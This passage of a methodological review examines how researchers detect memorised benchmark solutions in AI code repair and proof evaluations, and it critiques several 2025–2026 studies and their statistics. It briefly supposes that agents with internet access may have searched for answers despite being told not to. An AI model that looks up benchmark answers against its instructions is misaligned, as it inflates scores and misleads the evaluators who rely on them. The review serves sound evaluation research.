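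A higher success rate alone could produce the increase, because the percentages seem to cover failing patches as well as passing ones. Suppose a quarter of passing patches closely resemble the reference because there are few good ways to fix those bugs, and no failing patches do. An agent that passes 97% of the tasks would then have 24% of its patches above the threshold, and a model that passes 44% would have 11%. These are almost exactly the averages in the table. Shen and colleagues do not report how often the models passed when working alone. Comparing only passing patches would show how much of the difference success rates do not explain.

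The agents could have looked up the answer online, which would explain the increase. Shen and colleagues describe disabling web search for their later experiments on their own benchmark, but not for these runs. Knowing where to make the change cannot explain the increase, because the models working alone received the right piece of code and the agents had to find it.

### Moving vulnerabilities into new code

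Shen and colleagues then built PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 tasks that a model should not be able to solve by repeating an old patch. They started with real vulnerabilities from ARVO and kept only those where the developers' fix lay outside the *crash stack*, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. They moved each vulnerability into the newest version of the project where it still worked. They then changed the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and rewriting loops, so that the program behaved the same but the old patch no longer worked. Finally, they prepared a new reference patch for each task by hand.

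Hardly any patches for these tasks scored above 0.75: none from GPT-5.6 Sol, three (1.4%) from Opus 4.8 and two (0.9%) from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The fall gives some support to the memorisation explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of the tasks, with about 126 correct patches, under much stricter tests than SEC-bench uses. If 22% of those patches had closely resembled the reference, as on SEC-bench, about 28 would have scored above the threshold. If the SEC-bench matches occurred only because there are few ways to fix a bug, some should have appeared here too.

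However, the new tasks also differ in where the fault lies. Agents tend to make changes close to the crash. In one SEC-bench task, a mistake in the compiler of mruby, a Ruby implementation, caused a crash in the part that runs compiled programs. The developers corrected the compiler, but the agent added a check where the crash occurred. Such a patch passes SEC-bench's test but has little in common with the developers' patch. On PatchBench, about 40% of the patches scored 0, which Shen and colleagues attribute to agents changing entirely different parts of the code from the reference.

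SEC-bench contains 92 tasks where the developers' fix is also outside the crash stack, so Shen and colleagues could check how much the location matters. If agents' patches for those tasks also rarely scored above 0.75, the location of the fault would explain much of the fall, but Shen and colleagues do not report these scores. Running the agents on the original versions of the 213 PatchBench vulnerabilities would be an even better test, because the faults would be the same and only the move and the rewriting would differ.

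An agent that recited the developers' old patch, with the old variable names, would match the new reference patch less closely than the old one. Comparing each output with both patches would reveal this kind of recall.

### Near-matches in DDBench

In *DDBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar share of close matches but interpreted them differently. Their benchmark contains 60 past bugs from 13 distributed systems, which are programs that usually run across several machines. They tested ten models, each with and without extra debugging notes, and compared 204 passing patches with the developers' fixes. They first looked for lines that a patch shared with the developers' fix, then compared the syntax of the patches that shared any.

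| Relation to the developers' fix | Patches |
|---|---|
| No shared lines | 44 |
| Shared lines, but no shared structure | 12 |
| Partial overlap | 90 |
| Contains part of the fix and nothing else | 10 |
| Contains the whole fix and other changes | 5 |
| Logically equivalent but not identical | 38 |
| Shared lines, but could not be fully parsed | 5 |

Yan and colleagues read the agents' working records for the 53 patches that were equivalent to the fix, contained it or formed part of it. Of these, 47 were for six bugs, which they judged could be fixed in only a few natural ways. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of memorisation.

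The 53 patches are 26% of the 204, almost the same as the 25% of agents' patches that Shen and colleagues count as memorised. The two measures differ slightly, because Yan and colleagues compared structure and included only passing patches, while Shen and colleagues used a threshold on DiffBLEU and appear to have included every patch. Neither percentage shows whether a patch was recalled or written independently, but Yan and colleagues also checked what the close matches had in common.

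Most of the matches came from six bugs, which is good evidence that something about those bugs explains the matches. If a bug had only one sensible fix, many models would match it, which would not happen if they had memorised scattered fixes. However, if the fixes for those six bugs had been copied to many websites, many models could have memorised them. Yan and colleagues also already knew the developers' fixes when they judged how many natural fixes each bug had, and knowing one fix can make alternatives harder to think of. A fairer test would be to ask engineers who have not seen the fixes to repair the six bugs.

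Yan and colleagues describe the 204 audited patches as all the passing ones, but their results imply 251 passing attempts on the 31 hardest bugs alone, so the audit must cover only some of the runs. If it includes runs with the debugging notes, the notes may have led the models to the same fix. Agents also had internet access, although they were instructed not to search for the solution. Reading the working records should have exposed any obvious search, at least for the 53 closest matches.

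Yan and colleagues also checked whether models did better on older bugs, whose fixes have had more time to spread. The correlation between fix date and success rate was −0.109, meaning that models did slightly better on older bugs, as memorisation would predict. With 60 bugs, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.15, so the result is compatible with a moderate effect or none.

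### Consistency across repeated attempts

In addition to measuring similarity, Song tested whether a model writes the same patch each time. The idea is that a model reciting a memorised patch will repeat it, while a model working out a solution will vary. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine problems from SWE-bench Verified and ran each in five separate sessions. Song used greedy decoding, but small differences in how the hardware carries out calculations can still change the output.

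The score combines similarity to the reference with similarity between the attempts:

```
diversity = 1 − average similarity between pairs of attempts
score     = 0.5 × g + 0.3 × (1 − diversity) + 0.2 × (1 − σ)
```

Here *g* is the average line-level BLEU score between the attempts and the reference patch, and *σ* is the standard deviation of those scores. The similarity between two attempts is a weighted sum of syntax-tree similarity (0.4), BLEU (0.3) and edit similarity (0.3). Song chose the weights of the main score in advance, by judgement. A score of at least 0.8 counts as high, and a score from 0.6 up to 0.8 counts as medium.

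Two problems from the web framework Django scored 1.000 and 0.956. For each, the model wrote the same patch five times without explaining its reasoning first. A problem from the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.641, and the other six scored between 0.368 and 0.529.

Song reports that the score perfectly separates contaminated problems from genuine reasoning, with a *p*-value of about 0.012. But the two groups are the problems scoring above and below 0.6, so their scores could not have overlapped. A fairer comparison uses the three problems that Song selected in advance because other models had reportedly reproduced their patches. Those scored 1.000, 0.956 and 0.509, and two of the other six problems scored higher than 0.509. Song concludes that the third problem was wrongly labelled as contaminated. That may be true for Opus 4.6, but the 33% false-positive rate that Song reports for earlier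 labels is this one problem out of three.

The score also depends heavily on consistency. A model that wrote the same patch every time would score 0.5 even if the patch had nothing in common with the reference. The Astropy problem scored 0.641 for this reason. Its average similarity to the reference was only 0.283, which contributed 0.14, and the rest came from the five attempts being almost identical. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion. None of the five patches could be applied to the repository.

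Short outputs are also more likely to repeat. The two Django outputs averaged 154 and 256 tokens, while the six lowest-scoring problems all averaged more than 1,000. Suppose a second attempt has a 0.2% chance of departing from the first at each token. It would then match a 154-token output exactly 73% of the time, but a 1,156-token output only 10% of the time. Identical patches for the Django problems are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

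Opus 4.6 saw only the bug reports, not the repositories, but its patches for the two Django problems applied correctly and passed the tests in all ten attempts. This is the most persuasive result, though it is not part of the score. A patch normally has to reproduce the surrounding lines to apply, so the model must have memorised some of the file unless the report quoted it. Song does not report checking the two bug reports for quoted code or suggested fixes. This matters because an earlier manual review that Song cites found the solution in the report or its comments for 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches. Even if the reports contained neither, the model might have memorised the file as it was before the fix and worked out the change itself.

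### Looking for the fix in the repository's history

Wu and colleagues decided against comparing models' patches with the reference patches, because a model can infer a similar patch from the bug report or write a remembered fix differently. They expected remembered fixes to be even harder to recognise in agents' patches, because a long session can greatly alter the final patch. The SEC-bench results suggest that agents' patches can instead end up closer to the reference.

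Their tool, BenchChecker, therefore does not measure copying in models' patches. It first tests whether a model was trained on a repository by asking it to complete passages from the project that end in a rare, hard-to-guess word. It then checks whether the developers' fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff. If both are true, the tool counts the task as contaminated. The second step compares the reference patch with the project's later code, not with anything the model wrote.

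Wu and colleagues tested the tool on three open models whose training data they could search. It scored around 0.9 at identifying contaminated tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For every closed model they tested, the first step classified all the repositories as part of the training data. The result then depended only on the project's history and the model's cutoff date, so the tool would list the same contaminated tasks for two closed models with the same cutoff, even if they behaved differently.

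Removing those tasks lowered the scores of the leading systems. The highest-ranked one, which used the model Doubao-Seed, solved 78.8% of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 74.7% of the 174 that remained. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, its success rate fell from 45% (19 of 42) to 36% (9 of 25), but these samples are small. Nine of the ten leading systems showed a similar or larger relative fall on this group, but their results are not independent because they all faced the same 42 tasks. The removed tasks may also have been easier, since a fix that survives unchanged for years may belong to simpler code than one that developers later rewrite.

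Wu and colleagues also show that training on a fix does not guarantee that a model can use it. All ten leading systems failed 30 of the tasks that counted as contaminated. In 16 of them, the systems changed the wrong part of the code.

On RepoBench, a benchmark where models complete code from real repositories, the rate of exact matches was up to 60% higher for repositories in the training data than for others. This result comes close to measuring copying. A similarity score needs this kind of comparison with unseen code, although the two groups of repositories may also differ in how predictable their code is.

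### Applying the studies' rules to one another's results

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they summarise and interpret their scores. Raghavendra and colleagues compared averages and found no clear evidence of memorisation, while Shen and colleagues counted the highest scores and found a serious problem. The same set of scores could support both conclusions. If a quarter of an agent's patches averaged 0.9 and the rest averaged 0.4, the overall average would be about 0.53. That is close to Opus 4.6's Jaccard average on refactoring, which Raghavendra and colleagues found reassuring, but a quarter of the patches could exceed 0.75.

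Song's score and the audit by Yan and colleagues could lead to different conclusions about the same bug. Suppose a bug has only one natural fix, so a model's attempts have an average similarity of 0.95 to the reference, a diversity of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Song's formula gives a score of 0.956, which counts as highly contaminated and matches the score of one of the Django problems. Yan and colleagues would attribute the same similarity to the lack of alternative fixes.

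Shen and colleagues could use their existing patches to test whether high similarity scores come from memorisation or from bugs with only one natural fix, by checking whether the three agents' high scores fall on the same tasks. If the high scores were unrelated, all three agents would exceed 0.75 on only about 4 of the 300 tasks. If the scores came entirely from bugs with one natural fix, the agents would usually exceed 0.75 on the same tasks, perhaps 60 or more. A large overlap would leave both explanations possible, because the models may have memorised the same widely copied patches. A small overlap would count against the second explanation, because a bug with only one natural fix should produce a high score for every agent that solves it.

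## Confirming the result with other evidence

A model can benefit from training on a solution without writing it out, as Singh's models benefited from remembering a single value. A prover could similarly learn from a published proof which variable to induct on, then write every step in its own way. The resulting proof would look independent even if the prover would have failed without that knowledge. An evaluator who finds low similarity therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the solution's wording.

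### A controlled study of contamination

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, January 2026) shows in a controlled experiment how the effect of contamination grows with exposure, although it concerns answers to mathematics problems, not code or proofs. The researchers trained models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies would make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest's.

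Schaeffer and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of problems with a correct final answer, and loss, which is lower the more probability a model assigns to each token of the reference solution. A single copy in the training data was enough to bring the loss of almost every model below the limit they estimated for clean training with unlimited computing power. They extrapolated that limit from small models, but the fall in loss is clear. Accuracy hardly changed with up to 10 copies, then jumped at around 100. Token probabilities can therefore reveal contamination that has barely raised a model's score.

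In this experiment, the higher scores came from verbatim recall. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04% at every level of contamination they reported. The study therefore does not show that contamination can raise a score without such recall, and it was unlikely to, because models this small could solve almost none of the problems by reasoning. A larger model might combine a partly remembered solution with its own ability, and the models in Singh's experiment kept their gains when the problems were reworded.

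The effect of solution length depended on the number of copies and on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model chooses less probable tokens. At temperature 0, length made almost no difference to heavily contaminated models. With 316 copies, raising the temperature to 1 reduced the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the probability of reproducing a memorised solution of *T* tokens as:

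```
P(T) ≈ exp( −E × (T − 1) − A/(1 − α) × (T^(1−α) − 1) )
```

*E* is the part of the loss that stays constant throughout the solution, and *A* and *α* describe the part that shrinks as the model gets further into the solution. Depending on these values, recall can fall steeply with length or hardly at all, as in the section on short outputs. If *E* is 0.01 and *A* is 0, the model reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. If *E* is 0, *A* is 0.5 and *α* is 1.5, it reproduces them 41% and 39% of the time, and the probability never falls below 37% at any length.

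### Rewriting the tasks

If a model relies on a memorised solution, it should do worse when the task looks different. To test this, an evaluator rewrites each task without making it harder and compares the model's success rates on the two versions.

For formal proofs, one option is to change the names. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, did this with the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from a few axioms. Li altered the name of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem at five levels of noise. The lowest level replaced about 2% of the characters and the highest replaced all of them, with some random insertions and deletions. Five models attempted the 68 theorems five times at each level and five times with the original names.

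The changes caused a statistically significant drop in the success rates of GPT-4o (*p* = 0.02) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*p* = 0.0001). DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant change, with *p*-values between 0.09 and 0.31. All five models took longer to answer.

A drop like this can have causes other than memorised proofs. A reader can tell from the name `add_comm` that the theorem is about the order of addition, so someone who had never seen the game would also find random names harder. Li found that partial noise sometimes did more harm than complete randomness. Recall alone would not explain this, because partly altered names are easier to recognise. The test can also miss memorisation, because the structure of arithmetic stays the same and a model that recognised it could reuse a memorised proof with the new names. Li saw no model do this openly, but a model could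 do it without mentioning it.

Applying the same rewriting to unseen tasks would show how much harm it does without memorisation. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, came close to this by rewriting bugs from Defects4J and from GitBug-Java, a newer collection. They replaced names with synonyms and made small structural changes, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops, that left the code's behaviour unchanged. Each model received ten prompts for each version of a bug. All seven models did worse on the rewritten Defects4J bugs, by between 4 and 16 percentage points. Three of them also attempted the newer bugs:

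| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% |

The results for Claude and GPT-4o are consistent with the models having memorised some of the older fixes. But the GitBug-Java figures cover only 37 bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o mini. The models may also have seen the newer bugs in training, because those bugs date from January to October 2023 and the models' training data ended in October or November of that year.

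The way De Koning and colleagues selected bugs also exaggerates the drops. For each model, they counted only the bugs it had fixed at least once in their original form. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of fixing any bug on each attempt. In ten attempts it will fix about 46% of the bugs at least once, with an average success rate of 13% on those bugs. If it tries the same bugs again, without any rewriting, its success rate will return to 6%. This effect could explain almost all of StarCoder2's fall from 13.9% to 6.1%. It is probably much smaller for Claude, which fixed most of its bugs repeatedly. Testing the models on the original bugs a second time would measure the effect.

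Results for individual bugs can show where to look more closely. Claude fixed one bug in the Java library jsoup in all ten attempts, but failed all ten after the rewriting. Comparing the successful patches with the developers' fix would help show whether Claude had recited it.

The size of the drop also depends on how the benchmark is rewritten. *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair* (2025) reports that 11 models produced 49.48% fewer correct patches on average for another rewritten version of Defects4J. The drops De Koning and colleagues found, also expressed in relative terms, were about 6% for Claude and 46% for Llama 3.1 8B.

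An evaluator can also change a task so that the memorised solution becomes wrong. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) did this with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by giving the four arithmetic operators new meanings and stating them in the prompt. PatchBench similarly makes old patches useless by moving vulnerabilities into changed code. If a model still produces the old solution, this is strong evidence of recall, unless the model overlooked the change.

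### Comparing tasks from before and after the training cutoff

A sharp fall in scores on tasks published after a model's training data ended is another sign of memorisation. GPT-4's results on old and new Codeforces problems are an extreme example. But the newer tasks may just be harder. In the study by De Koning and colleagues, GPT-4o fixed 349 of 854 Defects4J bugs at least once (41%), but only 17 of 155 in GitBug-Java (11%). Both sets date from before the end of its training data, so the cutoff cannot explain the gap. The older fixes may have had more time to spread online, but De Koning and colleagues also describe GitBug-Java as harder, and no model fixed most of its bugs. Programming languages and libraries also change, and most Defects4J bugs are in code written for Java 1.6 to 1.8.

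Testing two models with different cutoffs helps to separate memorisation from difficulty. Suppose they score as follows:

| Tasks published in | Model with data to the end of 2023 | Model with data to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60% | 65% |
| 2024 | 40% | 63% |
| 2025 | 38% | 44% |

Both models attempted the same tasks, but the second model's score falls a year later than the first model's, which difficulty alone would not explain. Some of the second model's advantage on the 2024 tasks could still come from legitimate knowledge of that year's libraries.

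Wu and colleagues also used cutoff dates to remove contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This lowered success rates by 42.5% in relative terms for 2023 models but by only 5.2% for 2025 models. They interpret the trend as a sign that newer models generalise better. But the same trend could appear without memorisation if the removed tasks were easier. For example, a weak system might solve 20% of all tasks and 12% of the remaining ones, a relative fall of 40%, while a strong system might solve 79% and 75%, a relative fall of 5%.

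### Using token probabilities

If a model gives unusually high probabilities to the tokens of a published text, it may have trained on that text. An early study of bug benchmarks, *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024), compared models' average loss on benchmark code and on code from new repositories. These are some of the results, with SWE-bench Lite as a smaller relative of SWE-bench Verified:

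| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java code | SWE-bench Lite | New Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for each correct token, and a loss of 0.85 to 43%. Defects4J was therefore far more predictable for CodeGen than new Java code was. The results for SWE-bench Lite are less consistent, and for Llama it was less predictable than new Python code.

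The main problem is that the loss on Defects4J covers the whole file containing a bug, and a model can memorise the file without memorising the fix. Wu and colleagues also scored how well the loss identifies contamination, using the same scale as for BenchChecker, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, the loss scored 0.77 at identifying repositories in the training data but only 0.47 at identifying contaminated tasks. One of the fixes only replaces the value `1` with the variable `right`, which hardly changes the loss.

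Combining token probabilities with rewritten tasks gives somewhat better evidence. De Koning and colleagues found that, within the more familiar half of the bugs, success rates tended to drop more after rewriting when the bug was more familiar. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.40 across four open models. But for three of those models, the drop increased again on the least familiar bugs. Familiar bugs may also be easier, and success rates on easy bugs can drop more because they start higher.

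*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) allows for differences in predictability by comparing a model with itself. Its method, CoDeC, measures the average log-probability of a text, first alone and then with another text from the same dataset placed before it. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra example usually raises the model's confidence by showing the style and format. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the percentage of texts for which the extra example lowers the model's confidence.

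Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on the same scale, while loss alone scored 0.757. Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning of contamination and say a score below 60% is generally no evidence of it. They also recommend checking whether one model scores much higher than others on the same dataset.

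CoDeC does not show which individual solutions a model has memorised. After fine-tuning on some questions from the MMLU benchmark, a model also scored high on MMLU questions it had not seen. A prover fine-tuned on seL4 would probably score high on held-out seL4 theorems for the same reason. The method also failed on GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset. Its training for chat and reasoning had made it bad at continuing ordinary text.

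Senatorov and colleagues used CoDeC to audit Qwen3-4B, which had CoDeC scores of 45.9% on MATH and 28.2% on GSM8K. Pythia-1.4B, whose training data is older than both benchmarks, scored 14.9% and 1.3%. Qwen's scores are far above Pythia's but below the 60% mark, so comparing it with an older model and applying the fixed mark lead to different conclusions. On the version of GSM8K with redefined operators, all five models they tested scored 0%, including one that had scored 78.1% on the original. The models may still have recognised the problems, because if the audited texts included the operator definitions, an extra example would help a model predict that repeated format and so lower its score. Zawalski and colleagues warn that added labels can lower the score even for training data.

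### Sampling the same task repeatedly

Like Song's test of repeated patches, a method called CDD treats unusually consistent answers as a sign of memorisation. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) introduced it, and it needs only the model's text output:

1. Generate one answer by greedy decoding and 50 more at a temperature of 0.8.
2. Cut every answer to at most 100 tokens.
3. Calculate the edit distance between the greedy answer and each of the others.
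4. Find the share of the 50 answers whose distance is at most 5% of the longest answer's length.

CDD compares the model's answers with one another instead of with the reference, so it can detect recall of a version of the solution that the evaluator does not have. Its original rule flags a task if more than 1% of the answers are near-copies, so one near-copy among 50 answers is enough. Short answers can mislead both CDD and Song's test.

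*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested CDD on models with up to 410 million parameters, after fine-tuning them on known benchmark solutions. Fine-tuning updated all the parameters in some models and only a small add-on adapter in others. The table shows how accurately CDD and perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss, identified the HumanEval tasks that the largest model had been trained on. Guessing would give 50%.

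| What was trained | Copies of each solution | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter | 10 | 50% | 67% |
| Larger adapter | 10 | 84% | 100% |
| All parameters | 1 | 52% | 64% |
| All parameters | 5 | 58% | 100% |
| All parameters | 10 | 72% | 100% |

Each model went through its training data three times, so ten copies meant 30 exposures. Even then, the model with the small adapter wrote varied answers, and CDD did no better than guessing. This is direct evidence that varied outputs do not rule out contamination. The experiment measured only detection, so it does not show whether the exposure raised task scores. Large models may behave differently.

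### Models trained further by reinforcement learning

Many provers and coding models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces its successful answers. This can remove the traces that the other checks look for. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were fine-tuned on benchmark solutions and then trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Detection became less accurate on every benchmark and with every method tested. The longest run had only 156 steps, fewer than some released models receive, and the paper predicts that longer training would reduce all the detectors to near guessing. It also concludes that further training does not make models forget the contamination. The same may be true of the R1-Distill models that Anand tested.

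Reinforcement learning can also contaminate a benchmark without using its reference solutions. If developers train a model on the benchmark's tasks this way, it learns from its own successful attempts. Its proofs could then look nothing like the human-written references, so a similarity comparison would not reveal the contamination.

Researchers have begun to develop tests for contamination from reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes prompting a model for its most probable answer and then for a different solution. If the model's uncertainty follows a similar pattern in both, training may have fixed the model on one approach. But a theorem with only one natural proof would probably give the same result. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks for similar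 convergence in the model's reasoning.

*LaRA* (2026) uses the model's internal layers instead. For each released model, its test set has 30 problems from the model's reinforcement learning data and 30 from the 2026 AIME competition. With so few problems, a detector guessing at random could easily score between 0.35 and 0.65. A detector could also do well by recognising differences between the two sets of problems, even if the model had trained on neither. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) identifies scale and this kind of distribution shift as the two main reasons contamination tests fail.

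### Combining the results

The table below shows how to interpret a similarity score together with rewritten tasks and publication dates. "High" similarity means above the baseline for comparable unseen tasks. A "drop" means the model does worse on rewritten tasks, and a "date effect" means it does worse on tasks published after its training cutoff.

| Similarity | Drop on rewritten tasks | Date effect | What the results support | What to check next |
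|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | Memorised solutions probably raised the score | Remove the tasks with the closest matches and recalculate the score |
| High | Yes | No | Recall is likely, but the newer tasks may contain older material | Search for earlier copies of the newer tasks |
| High | No | Yes | The model may adapt memorised solutions, or the older tasks may be easier | Change the tasks so that the old solutions fail, and look for those solutions in the outputs |
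| High | No | No | The tasks may have one natural solution, or the model may not need the solutions it has memorised | Collect solutions from people who have not seen the reference |
| Low | Yes | Yes | The model may recall solutions in different words, or it may struggle with unfamiliar code and harder tasks | Compare the behaviour of programs or the dependencies of proofs |
| Low | Yes | No | Sensitivity to unfamiliar names or structure is more likely than memorisation | Apply the same rewriting to unseen tasks |
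| Low | No | Yes | The newer tasks may be harder, or the model may have learned answers that survive rewriting | Test a model with a different cutoff on the same tasks |
| Low | No | No | Independent work is the most likely explanation, but practice on the tasks during reinforcement learning remains possible | Check token probabilities if available, and test newly written tasks of similar difficulty |
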